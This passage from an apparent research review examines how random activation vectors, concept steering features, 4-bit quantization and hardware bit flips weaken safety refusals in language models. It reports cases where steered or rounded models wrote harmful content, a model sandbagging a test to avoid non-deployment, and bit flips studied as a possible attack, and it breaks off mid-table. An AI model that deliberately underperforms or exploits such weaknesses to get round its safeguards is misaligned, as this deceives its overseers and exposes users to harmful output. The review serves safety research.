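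For the first version, Korznikov and colleagues also varied the strength, c, using a single request for a bomb-making tutorial and 1,000 vectors at each setting. Falcon3-7B complied most often at c = 1, in 4% of trials, while Llama 3 8B reached 8% at c = 2. Stronger vectors did not always produce more harmful answers, because a badly disturbed model writes broken text, which they counted as safe. The dangerous disturbances are strong enough to prevent a refusal but weak enough to leave the model fluent, so a severe fault could be less dangerous in this respect than a moderate one.

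The failure rate also depended on the layer. In Llama 3 8B, it was highest when vectors were added at layer 15 of 32 and dropped sharply in late layers. The averages in the second version come from vectors added halfway through each model, in the region where Llama was most vulnerable. Accidental faults could occur in any layer, and if they were spread evenly, the average failure rate would probably be lower than 4.6%, even for disturbances of the same relative size.

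Smaller random changes can have almost no effect. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations within a plane instead of adding a vector to them. When both directions defining the plane were random, five of the six models showed little or no change in behaviour.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on random vectors, because the two changes differ greatly in size. A rotation alters only the part of the activation that lies in the chosen plane. In 4,096 dimensions, the part in a random plane is typically about 2.2% as long as the whole activation, so even a half-turn moves the activation by only about 4.4% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors moved activations by 50% to 200% of their length.

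### Checks on the judge and on general ability

Korznikov and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as the judge. They instructed it to label incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, even if those answers mentioned something harmful, so gibberish should not have inflated their rates of unsafe answers. An answer that gave harmful help after a disclaimer still counted as unsafe. When a request was for code, an answer counted as unsafe only if it contained code that would run.

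They also checked the judge against human labels. For each of the 100 requests, they took one answer that the judge had labeled harmful, given by Llama 3.1 8B under a random vector. Humans labeled six of the 100 answers safe, so the judge's precision was 94%. If the same error rate applied to all its harmful labels, the average of 4.6% would fall to about 4.3%.

This check can't detect harmful answers that the judge labelled as safe, and small judges have missed many harmful answers in tests with disguised prompts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore treat their compliance rates as a lower bound.

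The sample includes an answer labelled harmful for each of the 100 requests. Setting aside the six mistaken labels, at least one random vector overcame each refusal. The low average therefore doesn't mean that a few weak refusals failed while the rest were immune.

The study's strongest evidence that safety tuning can fail while other capabilities remain largely intact comes from tests of Llama 3.1 8B at a noise strength of c = 0.75. The noise rotated the model's activations by more than 30 degrees but lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than 1%. At the same strength, the model complied with 4.6% of the requests it otherwise refused. The strongest noise in Liu and colleagues' experiments caused a larger loss of measured knowledge.

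The loss of accuracy still understates how many answers changed. If the model originally answered 65% of the questions correctly and the vectors moved some answers to other options at random, a loss of one percentage point would mean that about 1.9% of its answers changed, which is less than half the rate at which refusals failed. But many more answers could have changed for the same loss if the vectors corrected wrong answers nearly as often as they made right answers wrong.

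### Vectors that stand for harmless ideas

Few developers would add a random vector to a model's activations on purpose, but some add vectors that represent a concept. Such vectors can come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations by combining a few components from a much larger set. These components are called features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as a programming language. Each feature has a direction in the activations, and adding that direction pushes the model towards the feature's subject.

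Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features from an autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding these features produced harmful answers 2 to 4 percentage points more often than adding random vectors at the same layer and strength. This may be because the model uses the feature directions in its own computations, so later layers respond to them more strongly than to arbitrary directions. The most harmful features seemed innocent, including one that represented "brand identity".

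In the second version of the paper, the main text gives 353 as the number of features that broke at least five refusals, but a figure caption gives 668. Both places give 668 in the first version, so 353 is probably the updated result. That would be slightly fewer than the 387 random vectors that did the same to Llama 3.1 8B, though Korznikov and colleagues added the random vectors at an earlier layer. The comparison at matched settings is better evidence that features do more harm than random vectors.

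No feature broke every refusal, and the worst one in the second version broke 35 of the 100. A feature that broke one refusal was usually only slightly more likely than average to break another. This makes unsafe vectors hard to screen out. A vector that breaks five of the 100 refusals would pass a test on ten randomly chosen requests nearly 60% of the time. Testing all 100 requests would catch it, but could miss a vector that breaks only refusals of requests outside the collection.

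Korznikov and colleagues then tried the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public service for steering Llama 3.1 8B, using the default settings. When they asked for a scam email, the model wrote one after a disclaimer that it wasn't really going to. In other answers, it presented the harmful material as fiction. The researchers had picked this feature because it was effective, so the examples can't be used to estimate the service's failure rate.

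These examples don't fully fit the idea that an answer's opening words decide the rest. The noise continued at every token, and the model complied after an opening that resembled a refusal. If lasting faults have the same effect, a safe opening would be weaker evidence than usual that the rest of the answer is safe.

Steering a model with a vector that represents a trait can make it more or less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, the vectors typically changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points, and some lowered it. Vectors tended to raise the rate if they pointed against the refusal direction and lower it if they pointed along it. When a simple jailbreak was added to the requests,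 a vector's overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in compliance rate between vectors in five of the six models.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 between the refusal direction and their 30 most harmful features. The findings can be reconciled because most of the effect that Li and colleagues measured didn't depend on direct overlap. When they removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, the average change on plain requests shrank by only 6% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that further refusal directions or nonlinear effects in later layers account for the remaining effect.

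Li and colleagues also sent harmless requests to the Qwen models and counted mistaken refusals. A vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced these refusals, while one that pointed along it greatly increased them. The vectors therefore changed how readily the model complied in general, and a developer who tested only harmless requests might mistake the effect of an opposing vector for an improvement.

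## Experiments that add noise to weights or round them

Outside laboratories, many more people change a model's weights than add noise to its activations. Chat models that run on phones and laptops are usually quantized, meaning their weights have been rounded to save memory. Researchers have compared quantized models with models whose weights contain random noise.

### How rounding changes a weight

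A weight usually takes up 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so software that rounds weights to four bits first divides them into small groups, often of 64. The simplest method spaces 16 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group and moves every weight to the nearest level. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.10, an error of −0.023.

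Gaussian noise has no upper limit and doesn't depend on the weight it is added to. The rounding error in this group can't exceed 0.025, half the distance between levels, and it depends on the group's other weights. If the largest weight were 1.20, the levels would be 0.10 apart and errors could reach 0.05.

Some methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, give the rounding error further structure. They run sample text through the model and choose rounded values that preserve its computations on that text. This procedure does not specifically protect refusals.

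W4A16 means that a model has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. A W4A4 model also rounds its activations to 4 bits, which introduces further errors as it processes each text.

### Llama 3 under rounding and noise

Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct under both kinds of rounding and under Gaussian noise. The last three columns give the harmful compliance rate according to each judge.

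| Disturbance | Perplexity | Average accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| W4A16 | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| W4A4 | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
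| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.05 | 9.6 | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.08 | 12.3 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.10 | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, α = 0.12 | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

For activation noise, α is the size of the noise as a fraction of the activations' standard deviation. Liu and colleagues describe the weight noise as absolute but give no unit for σ. A standard deviation of 1 would be far larger than most of the weights, which are no larger than a few hundredths. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to the weights of similar models and found that the models' answers became incoherent when the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01.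 Liu and colleagues' values of σ are therefore probably in thousandths.

The W4A16 result is the strongest evidence in the table that refusals are fragile. Harmful answers rose by about 10 percentage points according to all three judges, while average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The rates are consistent with a test set of 300 requests, in which case the HarmBench classifier labeled 31 more answers as harmful. If rounding had changed the labels of 60 answers, and each change was equally likely to be to harmful or to harmless, a net rise of 31 would be four standard deviations from zero.

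The evidence from weight noise is much weaker because the strongest level damaged the whole model. Perplexity rose from 8.3 to 20.8, and accuracy fell by 7.8 points, more than the 6-point rise in harmful answers on the HarmBench classifier. The strongest activation noise did even more damage, which probably explains why the judges disagree so widely in the last row.

Rounding also raised harmful compliance more than noise that did similar general damage. W4A16 and the mildest activation noise left accuracy almost equal, at 65.3% and 65.0%, but harmful compliance rose by 10.3 points under rounding and 3.5 under noise. W4A4 and the middle level of weight noise produced the same perplexity, although W4A4 reduced accuracy more. The HarmBench classifier labeled 25.7% of answers harmful under W4A4 and 15.7% under the noise. Either the pattern of the rounding error matters or this model reacted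 badly to it.

Qwen2-7B-Instruct didn't become less safe under W4A16, and its high starting rate doesn't seem to explain this. After further safety training, its starting rate was 11.0%, close to Llama's, and the same rounding lowered it to 8.7%.

W4A4 rounding broke the original Qwen model, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. The HarmBench classifier then classified none of the model's answers as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 72% as unsafe and the check for refusal phrases counted 100% as compliance.

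### Rounding against random errors of the same size

A direct way to test whether the pattern matters is to replace the rounding error with a random error of the same size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did this for two small models. If W is a table of weights and E is its rounding error, the quantized model uses W + E. Kaya also built models with

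W + aE,

where a was −1, ½ or 2. A value of −1 reverses every error. Six further versions of each model had random errors. In three of them, Kaya shuffled the real errors within their groups, and in the other three, Kaya replaced them with Gaussian noise of equal size.

Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and counted how often it went on to produce harmful content. Llama-3.2-3B received 400 jailbreak prompts. Both conditions are meant to weaken refusals, unlike the plain requests used in most noise experiments.

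| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rate) | 18.0% | 45.0% |
| Real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

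Rounding made Qwen comply more often and Llama less often, while random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change from rounding in either condition.

The slope and curvature terms from the theory of weight noise help to explain this. For a fixed error E, the change in a smooth measure of safety f is approximately

a E·∇f + (a²/2) EᵀHE.

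The slope term averages out over random errors but remains for a fixed error. Reversing the error changes the sign of the slope term but not the curvature term, so averaging the shifts from the real and reversed errors leaves only the curvature term. The curvature term is +1.6 points for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama. The slope term is larger in magnitude in both models, at +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama.

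A simple version of the claim that safety tuning ends at a sharp solution implies that errors of this size should make models less safe whatever their pattern. Kaya found no such tendency, which counts against that version, but six random errors per model are too few to rule out a small effect. A single random error can also matter, since one of them raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points.

The rounded Llama model also refused 15.2% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, so its lower compliance wasn't simply an improvement in safety. Ordinary quality checks could easily miss such shifts. Half the rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points while barely changing the probability that Llama assigned to ordinary answers.

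The effects were small for plain harmful requests with no opening supplied. Rounding raised harmful compliance from 1.6% to 4.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.4% to 0.5% in Qwen3-4B, and lowered it from 6.4% to 4.4% in Llama-3.2-3B. Only the change in Qwen2.5-3B remained significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

Kaya's judge probably underestimated harm. When Kaya labelled a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's answers by hand, the estimated rise with a supplied opening was 19.4 points, compared with 6.2 using the judge's labels. The two sets of labels differed mostly on answers that the 128-token limit had cut off. The hand-labelled estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points, but it is also positive.

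### Why tests of quantized models disagree

The number of bits explains some of the disagreement. With 8-bit weights, Kaya's three models gave different wording for most prompts, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of them. The labels changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful answers didn't shift reliably. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), a study of random changes to prompts, also found that safety held when both weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding weights to 4 bits while keeping activations at 16 bits (W4A16) tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% in Llama 3.

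At four bits, the rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 reduced-precision versions of six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 versions that used 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while a measure of text quality rose or stayed within two points of its original value.

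The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M had far less effect. None of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M versions changed a model's refusal rate by more than 3 points, as scored by the main judge. Kaya found no reliable shift from this format either. Q4_K_M uses about five bits per weight, counting the information about its levels. Another format with five bits per weight did make Qwen2.5-3B less safe, so the extra space doesn't explain Q4_K_M's smaller effect.

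The 68-point loss, in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, is an extreme case and needs careful interpretation. The same version gained 8.5 points on the quality measure, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference text. Such a large apparent improvement after rounding suggests the measure is a poor guide to whether the model still works properly. A missing refusal is also weaker evidence of danger than a usable harmful answer.

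Kadadekar's results offer some support for the idea that refusals depend on their opening words. Versions that lost more refusals also tended to begin their answers in more varied ways (r = −0.78 between the growth in distinct openings and the change in refusals). The refusal direction barely moved. Its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version Kadadekar measured, including those that lost most of their refusals. Rounding may still change how strongly a request activates this direction, but Kaya found that the strength of activation didn't reliably predict behaviour either.

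Small refusal margins are another likely cause. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured margins before and after rounding in a small model that decides in one pass instead of writing text. Rounding to four bits lowered the margins by about 0.43 and added random variation with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If that variation is normally distributed, a decision with a margin of 2 has about an 11% chance of flipping, compared with 0.02% for a margin of 5. Both effects were far smaller with eight bits.

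Rounding can tip a model's response to a borderline request either way, and models differ in how many such requests they face. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) compared 24 settings on four benchmarks and found that the effect of each method depended on the model. Developers therefore can't infer the safety of a quantized copy from its format alone. Some researchers have modified the rounding procedure to protect refusals (*Q-resafe*, 2025) or to restore them after fine-tuning (Tan, Song and colleagues, *Q-realign*, 2026).

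### The safety basin

Random errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding had little average effect in Kaya's tests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, examined much larger ones. They drew a random direction for the weights, d, and scaled it so that its length in each layer equalled the length of that layer's weights. They then tested models with weights

θ + αd,

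for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. At α = 0.1, the change is a tenth as large as the weights. Kaya's 4-bit rounding errors were about 9% as large.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small random changes to the weights left refusals intact, but beyond a certain distance from the original values, the harmful compliance rate rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. This basin was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version.

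They scored answers to 80 AdvBench requests by phrase matching, which can mistake gibberish for compliance. Such errors probably don't explain the whole pattern, because scoring with Llama Guard 2 gave a similar curve, and Llama 2's perplexity on ordinary questions stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. The harmful compliance rate was already high by then.

In sample answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, the direction of the weight change determined whether safety or arithmetic failed first. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem but also began a guide to creating and distributing viruses. At α = 0.25, an equal change in the opposite direction, it refused the request about viruses but failed to solve the arithmetic problem. At −0.5 and 0.5, it wrote gibberish.

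Scores on three subjects from the MMLU knowledge test changed more gradually than refusals did. One of the highest abstract algebra scores came at α = 0.2, away from the original weights. Peng and colleagues conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety.

However, differences in margins could produce much of the contrast. If a model refuses nearly all of 80 blatant requests by a wide margin, moderate noise will flip almost none of them, and many will fail together once the noise is large enough. The model answers many quiz questions by a narrow margin, so even slight noise changes some answers. A fairer comparison would use quiz questions that the model answers by margins as wide as those for its refusals.

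The basin is still good evidence against the strongest claims of fragility. Several models can continue to refuse plain requests after random changes to every weight. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result for W4A16, because rounding changes the weights in one particular direction. When they added random noise to the weights instead, harmful compliance rose only gradually, as measured by the HarmBench classifier.

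Later work found that the basin is uneven. *AsFT* (2025) computed an alignment direction by subtracting a model's weights before safety tuning from its weights afterwards. The model stayed safe under substantial changes along that direction but quickly became unsafe along directions linked to harmful behaviour. An average over random directions could easily miss these harmful directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) raised the number of random directions to 100, which makes the average more precise, but the sample is still unlikely to include a worst-case direction.

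The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Peng and colleagues averaged safety over the whole range of α to get a score out of 100. Removing the system prompt from an early version of Mistral 7B cut its score from 74 to 21. Fine-tuning can change the basin too. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that random weight changes reduced safety more slowly after one method for restoring safety than after ordinary fine-tuning.

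### Noise that restores suppressed abilities

A refusal usually suppresses something the model can do. If noise tends to disrupt such suppression before it damages the underlying ability, adding noise should also restore performance in models that hide their abilities. Tice and colleagues tested this on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights of models that were trying to do well and models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They raised the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeated this with five random draws. They then divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise. This ratio was at most 1.14 for models that were trying to do well and ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 for sandbagging models.

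Most of these models had only been told to give wrong answers, so their behaviour is weak evidence about suppression learned in training. Guessing also complicates the multiple-choice results. If a model deliberately scores 5% on questions with four options and noise makes it answer at random, its score will rise to about 25% without any recovered knowledge.

The school mathematics test GSM8K largely avoids this problem because the model has to work out a number. In one experiment, Mistral Large came across a developer's note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise, while two versions with added noise solved all 30. The need to underperform appeared only in the original model's written reasoning.

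Two password-locked models, fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, are a closer parallel to safety tuning. Without the password, a DeepSeek mathematics model's best GSM8K score with noise was five times its starting score. Noise also roughly tripled a Mistral 7B model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Neither model improved much with noise when the prompt contained the password.

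These results support the idea that trained suppression can fail while the underlying ability survives, but they don't show how often this happens. Tice and colleagues kept the best result from about 500 noisy versions of each model, so the ability only had to reappear in a few of them. This is a sensible way to look for hidden abilities, but estimating the risk from accidental noise would require the share of all noisy versions in which the suppression failed and the ability remained.

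## Experiments with simulated hardware faults

A hardware fault usually changes a single number in a model, but it can change that number enormously, whereas rounding changes every weight slightly. Researchers study the effects of these faults by deliberately flipping bits while a model runs, a method called fault injection. Because they insert every fault themselves, their results show how likely a failure is once a fault has happened, not how often faults happen in data centres.

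### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many models store their numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent e, and seven hold a fraction f. The value is

±(1 + f/128) × 2^(e − 127).

For 0.5, f is 0 and e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. The table gives the value after one bit flips and the result when the model multiplies it by an activation of 0.2.

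| Bit that flips | New value | Product with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 | 0.1008 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7×10^38 | 3.4×10^37 |

Of the 16 possible bit flips, only a flip of the highest exponent bit makes a typical weight enormous. Nearly all weights are smaller than 1, and this flip multiplies them by 2^128. Numbers of 2 or more already have a 1 in that position, so the same flip shrinks them almost to zero.

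Other number formats limit the damage from a bit flip. Float16 has only five exponent bits, and a flip of the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip changes its value by at most about half its range. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) found that models recovered best from flips in quantized integers, followed in order by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Rounding a model's weights to 8-bit integers can therefore make it more resistant to bit flips.

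### How the error passes through a layer

Each number that a layer produces is a sum of many products like those in the table. Suppose the layer produces 4,096 numbers of about 1 each, so its output vector has a length of 64. Flipping the lowest exponent bit of one weight raises one of the sums by 0.1 and moves the vector by about 0.16% of its length. The mildest random vectors in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments moved activations about 300 times as far. A disturbance as small as the bit flip will usually change the chosen token only if two candidates have nearly equal scores.

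If the highest exponent bit flips, a single product of 3.4×10^37 dominates the sum. When the next layer rescales the vector to a standard length, this huge number shrinks the others to almost nothing, so later layers receive hardly any information about the text. The calculation can also overflow, which produces infinities or values that are not numbers.

Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They flipped bits in the weights to imitate memory faults and in the activations to imitate computation faults. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on any task.

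Those averages include a few severe failures. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 84.0% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test. Accuracy fell to 62.8% when Huang and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of an activation while the model processed the prompt. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, which would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. Average accuracy did fall by 1.3 points when they flipped bits at random positions, so this one position could account for the whole loss.

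Accuracy also depended on which layers the faults struck. It held steady for faults in the early and middle layers and dropped for faults in the last three or four. Huang and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the layers after the fault, which can damp the error if there are enough of them. Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite pattern for refusals, which random vectors broke least often in late layers. The two findings are compatible, because a late fault may spoil an answer without turning a refusal into fluent compliance.

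Computation faults reduced multiple-choice accuracy most when they occurred as the model produced its first token. On BoolQ, these faults lowered Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.4%. The first token of a multiple-choice answer is usually the whole answer, so later faults had almost no chance to change the score. The result is therefore little evidence that early faults are especially harmful to refusals, even though refusals often depend on their opening words.

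In longer answers, the effect of a fault also depends on which token it hits. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token of Phi's solution to one mathematics problem. At most positions the final answer stayed correct nearly every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suggest that the rest of the reasoning depends on these tokens, as it would on a number in a calculation. A token at which a model either continues a refusal or abandons it could be similarly sensitive, though they did not test this.

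Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. In a 42-billion-parameter Phi model of this kind, weight faults during prompt processing lowered accuracy on the ARC science questions by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 in the small Phi model. Many of the faults presumably hit weights that the larger model was not using.

### Crashes, nonsense and fluent mistakes

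Flipping bits in a model's weights or activations misses many of the faults that can occur in a processor. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead flipped bits in registers, the small stores that hold the inputs to each instruction, while an Nvidia A100 graphics processor ran six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters.

With one flip, an average of 21.7% of runs ended abnormally, meaning that the program crashed or the output differed by at least one token. With eight flips, 85.6% did. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of making a run end abnormally, eight flips would do so in 85.9% of runs, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently.

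Crashes were common because many registers hold memory addresses. A flipped bit in an address can send the program to memory it isn't allowed to use, and the system then stops it. Flips in the 13 lowest bits of a register crashed about 17% of runs but silently changed the output in fewer than 1%.

Silent errors came mostly from flips of the highest exponent bit in 32-bit numbers. These flips changed the output without causing a crash in up to about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, an intermediate result jumped from about 0.2 to 6.8×10^37.

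A crash can disrupt a service, but it doesn't give anyone a harmful answer. For refusals, the silent errors matter more, and their effect depends on what the text looks like. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped each bit of a model's weights with a fixed probability, which they varied from 10^−12 to 10^−4. They gave competition mathematics or programming problems to models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, then sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

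- meaningless strings of tokens
- text that drifted between languages
- fluent text with faulty reasoning
- answers that stopped too early

At low error rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but badly reasoned, while at high rates they were meaningless. On the programming problems the change was abrupt, and every corrupted answer was meaningless above 10^−9.

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so a bit-flip rate of 10^−9 means about 128 flips. About eight of those would hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, so the collapse is unsurprising. At 10^−12, nearly nine in ten copies of the model would contain no flips, so some of the faulty reasoning at the lowest rates may have been the models' ordinary mistakes.

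A fault could turn a refusal into usable help only if the model's output stayed fluent. Meaningless text gives no usable help, but a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count it as compliance. Accuracy scores, used as a check on capability, can also mislead. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that these scores can make models look resilient to random bit flips while the quality of their text falls significantly. A study of refusals under faults should therefore check the text itself as well as any multiple-choice score.

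### Rare collapses and chosen faults

A quantized model usually still works after a very large number of random bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the main weights of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.03%, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity rose above 100, their threshold for catastrophic damage, in 26 of 500 trials. The worst trial reached 6,442, but most stayed close to the model's normal value of about 25.

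Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses to single bits, each of which ruined the model when flipped alone. The weights containing these bits all multiplied the same unusually large activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights has about 30 times the usual effect on the layer's output.

The researchers ran 1,000 similar trials on each of four larger models. Perplexity passed 100 in 0.1% of trials for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, 0.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two 7-billion-parameter models were at opposite ends of this range, so size alone does not determine how often random flips cause a collapse.

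Deliberately chosen faults do far more damage than random ones. Flipping 2 to 18 chosen bits pushed perplexity above 100 in each of eight models, while Qwen2.5-7B stayed below 100 in 96.6% of trials with about 15.7 million random bit flips.

Worst-case results don't show how often accidental faults cause failures, because an accident has to hit a dangerous bit by chance. In each trial on Qwen2.5-7B, any given bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. If each collapse came from a single critical bit, a failure rate of 3.4% would imply about 115 critical bits among roughly 52 billion. A single random flip would then have about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one of them, even though flipping a critical bit destroys the model every time.

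That estimate applies only to 8-bit integer weights and to the collapse of ordinary text. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit of any weight can make that weight enormous, so a much larger share of flips is dangerous. The bits that matter most for refusals may also differ from those that matter most for ordinary text.

### Faults that reach many requests

When many users share the same system prompt, a server can process it once, store the results in the key–value cache, and reuse them for every request. A bit flip in this shared block of memory affects all those requests until the server discards or recomputes the block.

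Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in such a block while Qwen3-8B ran on vLLM, a widely used serving program. They were studying a possible attack, so they chose two bit positions where a flip leaves the text coherent, the highest fraction bit and the sign bit. But they picked 30 locations at random, so the results are also relevant to accidental flips of those bits. The table gives the results for the highest fraction bit, and those for the sign bit were similar.

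| Task | Answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Refusing medical advice | 17% | 0.45% | about 3% |

A changed answer was often still correct. For example, a program can use different variable names and still pass the same tests, whereas a different short answer to a trivia question is usually wrong. Counting every changed answer as an error would therefore greatly overstate the damage in most of these tasks.

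In the refusal task, the system prompt described a software company's assistant and included a rule to decline requests for medical advice. Yamamoto and Matsuura used 89 borderline requests that the model answered without that rule. The refusals therefore came from an instruction, not from safety tuning, and the possible harm was mild.

The flips caused 12 failures in 2,670 tests, all on two requests. In each failure, the model began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to a pillow. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a steered model.

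The model sometimes got each of these two requests wrong even without a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each request from the undamaged model and called a request fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Fragile requests made up 13% of the refusal tests but accounted for all 12 failures. This fits the margin argument that borderline requests account for most of the risk.

For comparison, the researchers changed only which requests the server processed together. This also altered 17% of the answers in the refusal task but produced no failures. The comparison is weak because it involved only one answer per request. At the flips' failure rate, 89 answers would contain 0.4 failures on average, so finding none doesn't show that flips are more dangerous than ordinary changes in batching.

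Faults during training could have even wider effects, because every copy of the finished model would inherit the damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into matrix multiplications during training. Some behaved like harmless numerical noise, while others caused brief spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the model's parameters. The experiments measured training stability, so they do not show whether a fault during safety tuning could weaken refusals without disrupting anything else.

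### Evidence on refusals and harmful actions

Most fault-injection studies measure accuracy or fluency rather than refusal, so there is little direct evidence of how random faults affect refusals that come from safety tuning.

The nearest evidence comes from agents, models that use tools over several steps to complete a task. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested three models with 27 to 30 billion parameters. In each faulty run they picked one weight at random and flipped two of its bits, because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair a single flip in memory. They left the damaged weight in place for the whole run. They carried out more than 4,300 faulty runs and more than 2,400 normal ones.

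Many of the failures were obvious. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, Qwen3.6-27B ended 11.3% of its faulty runs by repeating one token until it reached a limit. That is close to the 12.5% chance that two random flips would include the highest exponent bit if the weights were in bfloat16. Only 1.3% and 4.8% of the other two models' runs ended this way, so such a flip doesn't always destroy a model's output.

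Under other faults, the agent still wrote fluently but made mistakes. It misread a number, made an unjustified change to a transaction or sent a warning to the wrong place. Each action had a valid format, so a check for malformed output would not have caught it.

Rubey and colleagues also used Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios in which an agent has a chance to do something harmful. The share of runs with a harmful action rose in one model and fell slightly in the other two.

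| Model | Normal runs | Faulty runs |
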